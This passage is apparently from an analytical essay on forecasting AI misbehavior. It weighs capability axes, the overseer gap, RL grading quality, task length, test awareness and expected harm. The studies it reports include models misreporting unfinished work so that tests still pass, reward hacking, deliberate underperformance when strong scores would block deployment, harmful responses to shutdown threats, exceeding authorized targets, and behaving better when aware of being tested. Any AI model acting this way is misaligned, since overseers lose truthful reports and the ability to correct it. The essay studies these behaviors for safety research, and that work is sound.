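Epoch AI suggests interpreting a score through the results it predicts on particular benchmarks. An analyst could reverse this to place people on the scale, by giving experts a benchmark and finding the ECI at which a model would get the same score *p*:

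ECI = *D* + ln(*p*/(1−*p*))/α

On the earlier imaginary benchmark, with a difficulty *D* of 140 and an α of 0.2, experts who score 90% would be placed at 151. The estimate becomes unstable near the top of the benchmark, where a score of 98% corresponds to about 159.5 and a score of 99% to 163. One faulty question in a hundred can therefore move the experts' position by three months of AI progress. Their position would also vary between benchmarks, since people's strengths and weaknesses don't match those of AI models.

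Even a stable human mark would only show where models match people on tests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues infer that each ECI point has recently sped up software research more than earlier points did. If so, a given number of points above the human mark does not correspond to a fixed gain in real work.

An ECI target converted from another scale could be much too low for real work if it was chosen to match benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress at the current pace. The companies' tasks are messier than METR's, so the gap doesn't prove that ECI is wrong.

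### Time horizon

METR's time horizon is the only one of these capability scales with human units. Nguyen and Fithian describe how METR built the version that it used until May 2026. Software engineers attempted 228 tasks, usually with about four attempts per task, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks there were too few valid attempts, so METR used an expert's figure. AI models then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve for each model:

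log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

The 50% time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*), the human time at which the right-hand side is zero. A model is reliable only on much shorter tasks. If *b* is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take humans about 5.4 hours.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace holds, the wait for a horizon of *H* hours is

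months = 3.6 × log₂(*H*/27)

A work-month (167 hours) is 2.6 doublings away, or about 9.5 months, which puts it in early September 2027. A work-year (2,000 hours) is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months, which puts it around the start of October 2028.

If the true current horizon is half or twice 27 hours, each date moves by only one doubling, or 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The dates depend more on the period used to calculate the doubling time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so the average doubling time since then is about five months. At that pace, the horizon would reach a work-month in 13 months and a work-year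 in 32.

A harder problem is that almost nobody has measured tasks of this length. METR (2026) noted in March that none of its roughly 230 tasks took more than 30 hours and that its intervals often spanned a factor of two in both directions. The estimates get less precise near the top of the range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, that interval covers 13 months of progress. METR has since added longer tasks, but timing people on year-long ones is hardly practical, since having two people do each of 50 such tasks would take 100 person-years.

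The relationship between task length and difficulty may also change beyond the range of the data. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours. Models would reach a work-year horizon sooner if difficulty levelled off again, and later if it rose steeply.

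METR (2026) called it "fraught" to speculate about horizons of months or years. One reason is that different reasonable choices of tasks could give quite different trends. Another is that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human work that takes months requires collaboration.

### Why a long task is not a superhuman one

A time horizon compares a model with an ordinary professional. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task would take a new hire or freelancer with little background two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. A model with a work-year horizon would succeed at half of the tasks that take such a newcomer a working year. Such a model would be very useful, but its horizon wouldn't show that it outperforms the best experts.

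A task's length doesn't determine its difficulty. Translating a large program into another language can take a year without including a single step that a competent engineer finds hard. Finding the flaw in a proof can take ten minutes and still be too hard for nearly everyone. This axis also can't show a system's ability to do tasks that no human can complete, because those tasks have no human completion time. That ability is one of the clearest signs of superhuman skill.

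METR also measures its horizons on work that a program can score. Models do worse on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a horizon of one work-year in software could therefore have a horizon of a few hours or less in another field.

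Even for coding alone, forecasters don't agree on which horizon to mark. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation. In April, Kokotajlo had lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. With the four-month doubling time he assumed, the lower requirement would be reached more than six months sooner.

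### How far the line has to reach

Whatever target the analyst picks, readers need to know how far it lies beyond the data. A useful measure is the distance from the newest model to the target, divided by the range that the models on the plot cover. Suppose a misbehavior plot runs from GPT-4 to a model with a 27-hour horizon in November 2026:

| Axis | Range of the data | Distance to a work-month | Distance to a work-year |
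|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 44 months | 0.2 times the range | 0.5 times the range |
| Time horizon in doublings | 8.7 doublings | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Time horizon in hours | 27 hours | 5 | 73 |

The models and targets are the same in every row, yet the work-year is either half a range away or 73 ranges away. This ratio, *k*, largely determines the statistical uncertainty of the forecast. If *n* models spread evenly along the axis and scatter around the line by σ, the standard error for a new model at the target is roughly

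σ × √(1 + 1/*n* + 12(*k* + ½)²/*n*)

With 24 models, this is 1.2σ when *k* is 0.5 and 52σ when *k* is 73. An analyst could exploit this difference by choosing the axis on which the target looks closest. But the formula assumes a straight trend, and a small *k* isn't evidence that the trend will stay straight. A report should give *k* for the axis it uses and for at least one other.

The range has to be that of the misbehavior data, which is often much shorter than that of the capability data. The audit results that Leike compared run from May to November 2025, so extending them to the end of 2027 means extrapolating by about four times the length of that period. On OpenAI's loss scale, where the data run from GPT-4 at 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761, a target of 0.70 gives a *k* of 0.4 and a target of 0.60 gives 1.1. Nobody has good evidence for preferring either target.

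### Marking the target by function

An analyst can also define the target by what the systems do, such as fully automating AI research. The AI Futures Project defines all its milestones this way. Its "automated coder" is a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A milestone like this doesn't depend on how a scale was built. Once a system reaches it, anyone with the data can mark the target on every axis by recording that system's date, compute, loss and index score.

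Until then, the analyst has to forecast where the milestone lies, but can at least partly measure progress toward it. For coding, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead prefer to track uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They subtract 1, since an uplift of 1 means AI adds nothing, and extrapolate the remainder. If uplift rises from 1.5 to 2, AI's contribution has doubled. Research automation can also serve as the horizontal axis, as it does in risk estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

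Functional measures depend heavily on what companies disclose. Much of the evidence on uplift comes from employees' own estimates, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suspect may be too high. The function measured also has to fit the question. A company might automate its research with systems whose work people can still check, or it might lose the ability to check some work long before it automates its research. Someone worried about oversight could instead mark the point at which expert reviewers miss, say, half of the serious errors deliberately planted in a model's work. Developers could start measuring that miss rate now, and the plot would then show how close models are to that point.

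## Which quantity governs misbehavior in superhuman systems

An analyst can extend a misbehavior trend to superhuman systems only if the quantity on the horizontal axis still governs behavior in those systems. Release date doesn't, since it is only a proxy for whatever developers changed between models. Better candidates are general capability, a model's ability relative to whoever checks its work, the amount of reinforcement learning (RL) in its training, and the length of the tasks it performs. A model's awareness of being tested also matters, because it affects test results.

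### General capability

*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives three reasons to expect risk to rise with capability. More capable models may be more likely to become egregiously misaligned, meaning they strategically deceive and work against their developers. Companies will also give them more important work with less supervision. Finally, a more capable model that tries to cause damage or escape control will be better at it.

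Only the first reason concerns a model's propensity to misbehave. The other two concern its opportunities to do so and the harm it can cause, so they could be correct even if the misbehavior rate falls.

The first reason also depends on something narrower than general capability. Redwood Research is mainly worried about opaque reasoning, the thinking that a model doesn't write down, because developers can't see plans made this way. Redwood expects opaque reasoning to grow with capability, but would expect much less risk from equally capable models whose reasoning stayed readable. Transformer, an AI news outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra relies less on written reasoning than its predecessors.

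Redwood Research also guesses how large the risk would be if a developer made no special effort against hidden misalignment:

| How much AI speeds up AI research | Risk, as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.25% |
| 10 times | 5% |
| Full automation | 25% |

Between the first two rows, the speedup roughly triples while the risk grows twentyfold. Redwood Research calls these numbers very uncertain. They combine all three reasons, so they can't be read as misbehavior rates or used to draw a line on a misbehavior plot.

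The opposing view is that stronger models generalize better from alignment training. Its best evidence comes from four Claude models that went through post-training together, among which those with stronger pretraining got better audit scores. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some support from a more controlled setting. With the same reward design and clean data, the rate of reward hacking fell from 25.5% for a model with 2 billion parameters to 11.9% for one with 32 billion. With ambiguous data, however, the largest model hacked the reward in 15.8% of cases, more than the 14.5% for a model a quarter of its size with clean data, so a flaw in the training setup could cancel the benefit of a fourfold increase in size.

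Differences between developers can be much larger than that. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models on routine office tasks in 35 simulated workplaces. While reading emails or documents, the model came across a threat, such as its own shutdown, and a chance to respond harmfully. Misalignment rates differed by up to 62 percentage points between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rates, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was close to zero. General capability does not explain this ranking well, because the same developer's strong and light models were together at one end.

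A fixed set of tests can also make greater capability appear to reduce misbehavior more than it does. Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) that misbehavior is most common on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. Suppose every model cheats on 5% of tasks it finds easy and 40% of those at its limit. If half of the test tasks are at an older model's limit and only a tenth are at a newer model's, the older model would cheat on 22.5% of the test and the newer one on 8.5%, even though both are equally prone to cheat on tasks at their limit. This drop may not carry over to actual use, because users will give the newer model harder work.

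Impossible tasks avoid this problem because they are beyond every model. Greenblatt notes that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of them even when clearly told not to, much like earlier models, although its general audit scores were much better. But developers have since shown that they can reduce this kind of cheating too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases when given a difficult or impossible task, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

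### Ability relative to the overseer

Alignment is still "on easy mode", as Leike puts it in *Alignment is not solved*, because researchers can read models' outputs to create training examples, check transcripts and judge whether a fix worked. Once people can't follow a model's actions, developers would be trying to improve a score when they can't inspect what it measures.

This suggests putting the overseer gap on the horizontal axis:

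overseer gap = ability of the model − ability of whoever checks its work

The case for this axis is that training can only correct mistakes that the overseer notices. If a model produces convincing but wrong work and the overseer approves it, training rewards the model for misleading people. The same training method could therefore produce good behavior in models less capable than the overseer and bad behavior in more capable ones.

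Several researchers expect problems at about that point. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls overseeing systems smarter than humans the crucial problem, and Greenblatt expects many methods to break down once models are far beyond human level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks problems are particularly likely when AI systems go from being less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they can then hide their actions in many more ways. If Amodei is right, the misbehavior trend will bend near a gap of zero, and a line fitted to today's models won't predict that change.

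If the overseer is always an unaided human expert, the gap between model and overseer is the model's capability minus a constant. Plotting misbehavior against the gap instead of capability therefore moves every point sideways by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged. The two axes give different trends only if the overseers also improve, for example by using AI assistants. Suppose models gain 15 points a year on a capability index and their AI-assisted reviewers gain 12. After three years, the models are 45 points more capable, but the gap has grown by only 9. A forecast based on capability would extrapolate five times as far as one based on the gap.

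Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on this gap. They treated oversight as a game between an AI overseer and an AI model trying to defeat it. In their debate game, two debaters argued for opposing answers and a judge tried to pick the correct one. The researchers used Chatbot Arena Elo ratings to measure the models' general ability and calculated separate ratings for their skill in the game.

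One estimate is that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time against a system 400 Elo points above the overseer, and less often against stronger systems. This estimate allows for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. If general ability translated directly into skill at the debate game, a player 400 points behind would win only about 9% of the time. Debate does better because stronger judges were more accurate, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. Still, an overseer that fails almost half the time offers little protection. The debaters in this experiment also argued against each other as instructed, whereas more advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

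Engels and colleagues measured whether oversight works, which is only part of what governs misbehavior. A model could be far more capable than its overseers and still behave well if its earlier training gave it good motives that lasted. Leike thinks people may never have to oversee a superintelligence directly. They would need to build a trustworthy AI researcher that is about as good at alignment as they are and whose work they could still read. That researcher could then work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

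A commenter on Leike's post objects that closely related models tend to make the same mistakes. If one Claude model reviews another's research, the reviewer's high capability score may be a poor predictor of whether it will notice errors they share. The overseer gap would then look smaller on the plot than it is in practice.

A company also has to use the oversight it is capable of. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Cost or negligence can widen that gap even when the reviewers are good enough. A plot based only on the ability of the best available reviewers would not show this.

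### The amount of reinforcement learning

Greenblatt's April 2026 post describes a pattern that many ordinary tests would miss. In Greenblatt's experience, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, left out problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. For example, Opus 4.5 was supposed to change how a program handled simultaneous tasks. It added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. Its report presented this as a choice made for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it said no.

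Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking and thinks its main cause is poor grading during RL. If a grader can't distinguish finished work from work that merely looks finished, RL rewards both. The behavior was worst on difficult tasks whose results were hard to check, which fits this explanation. But the evidence is mostly one researcher's experience with unusually demanding projects, and Greenblatt says some of the failures might come from lack of ability.

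Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide a more systematic test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took several checkpoints (saved versions) from one RL run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed.

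The difference between the copies shows whose preferences the model follows. If the first copy uses a certain style in 80% of its programs, and the second, whose grader dislikes that style, uses it in 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both authorities would have a gap of about zero, and one that follows the leadership would have a negative gap.

The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while preferences between other authorities changed much less. In one test of honesty, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish its task without it. Here too, the model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

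These checkpoints are the cleanest RL axis so far because they share a base model and a developer but differ in the amount of RL. Misbehavior did not simply increase with RL, however. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined part of o3's capabilities training and found that successful reward hacking in the training tasks stayed very rare. In a test where the model could falsify a survey about seeking power, the rate of misaligned actions rose and fell with no significant net change. Leike makes a similar point about model generations, since developers greatly expanded RL in 2025 while audit results improved.

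The quality of the grading probably matters more than the amount of RL. A useful axis would therefore count how often training rewards bad work:

wrongly rewarded attempts = number of RL attempts × share that the grader wrongly rewards

Suppose one developer trains a model on 10 million attempts, of which the grader wrongly rewards 1%, and another trains a model on 4 million attempts, of which the grader wrongly rewards 5%. The second model has had less RL but has received twice as many rewards for bad work (200,000 compared with 100,000). A developer could estimate the grader's error rate by asking experts to regrade a random sample of attempts.

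This measure connects RL to the overseer gap. As models become more capable than their graders, the share of wrongly rewarded attempts should rise, and more RL would then do more damage. The experts who regrade the sample would also have difficulty judging the attempts, so the estimate would be too low for the tasks that matter most.

RL compute, measured in FLOP, would be easier to compare across models, but developers rarely publish it. Outsiders can use the capability that pretraining loss doesn't explain, such as the gap between GPT-4o and o1, as a rough substitute. This substitute can't separate RL from other post-training or measure the quality of the grading.

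### The length of reasoning and action

Superhuman systems will probably work on much longer tasks than today's models, which gives them more chances to go wrong. If a model has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving at each action, independently of the others, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in *n* actions is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of being misbehavior, the chance of at least one incident in a task is about 10% for 100 actions and 63% for 1,000. A developer could halve the rate per action and see no improvement per task if tasks became twice as long. Greenblatt has noticed that cheating seems more common when agents put more work into a task, though large tasks may also differ in other ways.

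Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how length affects the kind of errors models make. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has high bias, and one that picks a different answer each time has high variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

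The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, though not every model on every task. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers checked whether difficulty explained this by comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar.

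Model size had no such consistent effect. Among the Qwen3 models, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. For example, if a larger model reduces bias² from 0.08 to 0.02 and variance from 0.04 to 0.02, total error falls from 0.12 to 0.04, but incoherence rises from 33% to 50% because bias fell faster. Variance fell faster with size on easy questions than on hard ones, which lowered incoherence on the easy questions.

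Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A critical post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the ratio is a poor measure of danger, because a very capable system could make few errors and still score as highly incoherent. It also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as coherent as those of smaller models. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that the effect of size is complex but the effect of length is "extremely robust". Sohl-Dickstein also argued that incoherent errors are less worrying because bad behavior would be less consistent across copies of a model.

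The reply is reasonable for random mistakes but less reassuring about flawed rewards. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on the wrong objective could pursue it consistently, and that this bias might dominate as other errors shrink. Because they chose tasks with clear right answers and little risk of a misspecified reward, their result can't rule out the apparent-success-seeking that Greenblatt describes.

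Length is more useful in a misbehavior plot as a second variable than as a replacement for capability. An analyst could plot separate misbehavior trends for tasks of 10, 100 and 1,000 actions. The analyst should measure the length of actual attempts rather than the reasoning allowance, because a larger allowance slightly reduced incoherence in most of the models tested, while attempts that ran long on their own were more incoherent.

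### Awareness of being tested

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the measured rate can fall without any improvement in ordinary use. Let *a* be the share of test cases that the model recognizes. The measured rate is then

measured rate = *a* × rate when aware + (1 − *a*) × rate when unaware

Suppose models misbehave in 5% of the cases they recognize as tests and 30% of those they don't. An older model recognizes 10% of the tests, so its measured misbehavior rate is 27.5%. A newer one recognizes 60%, so its measured rate is 15%. If neither model suspects a test in ordinary work, both misbehave in 30% of cases there.

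Choosing another horizontal axis can't solve this problem. The newer model usually has more compute, capability and RL, so the false improvement appears on those axes as well as on date. Even a perfect fit, confirmed on held-out models, might only show that awareness is rising predictably.

OpenAI's study of o3 shows that awareness can rise without training on safety tests. During capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test about falsifying records, the model increasingly reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored while its reasoning stayed about the same length. In ordinary use, OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT responses. These figures come from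 different models, but they suggest that *a* is much higher in tests than in use.

Experiments also show that awareness of being evaluated can change behavior. Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced such behavior.

The effect doesn't always make a model look better, because a model can incorrectly predict what a test rewards. In one OpenAI test, o3 received information that scoring too well would block its deployment. Between late capabilities training and release, the share of cases in which it reasoned about grading and oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share in which it deliberately underperformed or took other misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

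The size of the effect is also disputed. Leike concluded that awareness played a minor role in the improvement up to Opus 4.5, but this may not be true of newer models. GPT-6 Astra's outputs showed much more awareness than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and according to Transformer, Apollo Research concluded that this limited what its tests could show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The drop from 48% to 0% may reflect better training, more awareness or both.

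Counting only the awareness that models voice can also mislead. In the test about falsifying records, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of cases late in o3's capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't know whether the model gained better reasons for behaving well or stopped writing down the old ones. The best available check is to suppress awareness inside each model and measure the misbehavior rate again.

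### A falling rate with a rising risk

Even a correctly measured misbehavior rate is only one part of the risk:

expected harm = misbehavior rate × number of opportunities × average harm per case

Suppose a newer model misbehaves much less often than an older one, but companies trust it with more tasks and more powerful tools:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior rate | 1% | 0.2% |
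| Opportunities to cause harm | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Average harm per case | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

The rate fell by 80%, but expected harm rose tenfold. To keep expected harm constant, the rate would have had to fall to 0.02%. That would have been a drop of about 3.9 in log-odds, but the actual drop was 1.6.

Mythos Preview could be both Anthropic's best-aligned model and its riskiest at the time. Anthropic noted that it worked with more autonomy than any earlier model. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes the company's explanation, which compares the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because a skilled guide can take them on harder climbs.

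GPT-6 Astra has a lower measured rate of misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol but could do more harm. It never exceeded its authorized target in the test that Sol failed 48% of the time. But OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A measured rate of zero doesn't remove this risk, because even if a test finds no failures in 300 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

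Better information can also raise a risk estimate even if the model hasn't become worse. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". Its August 2026 risk report attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

General capability can therefore be a good axis for risk even if it is a poor one for the misbehavior rate. It affects how much work companies give a model and how much damage the model can do, which are Redwood Research's second and third reasons. The misbehavior rate may depend more on the overseer gap and the quality of RL grading. To forecast risk, an analyst should estimate the rate, the number of opportunities and the harm per incident separately, then multiply them.

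### What outsiders can measure now

Outsiders can already measure some of these quantities well, but others depend on information that only developers have:

| Quantity | What outsiders can measure | What they need from developers |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Index scores and time horizons of released models | Results for unreleased models |
| Overseer gap | How many planted errors human or AI reviewers miss | How much checking the company actually does |
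| Amount of RL | RL compute and checkpoints in open projects | RL compute and grading errors for closed models |
| Length of work | Number of actions and running time | Full reasoning records, where these are hidden |
| Test awareness | Voiced suspicion, and the effect of telling a model it is being tested | Access to the model's internal states |
| Opportunities and harm | Public incidents and some usage figures | Internal use, permissions and unreported incidents |

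Of the quantities outsiders could measure today, the overseer gap is the most neglected. A research group could measure how many planted errors expert reviewers miss, with and without AI assistance. If reviewers missed half of 200 errors, the estimated miss rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, assuming the misses are independent. Repeating the test with each new model, using errors as subtle as that model can make them, would show whether reviewers are keeping up.
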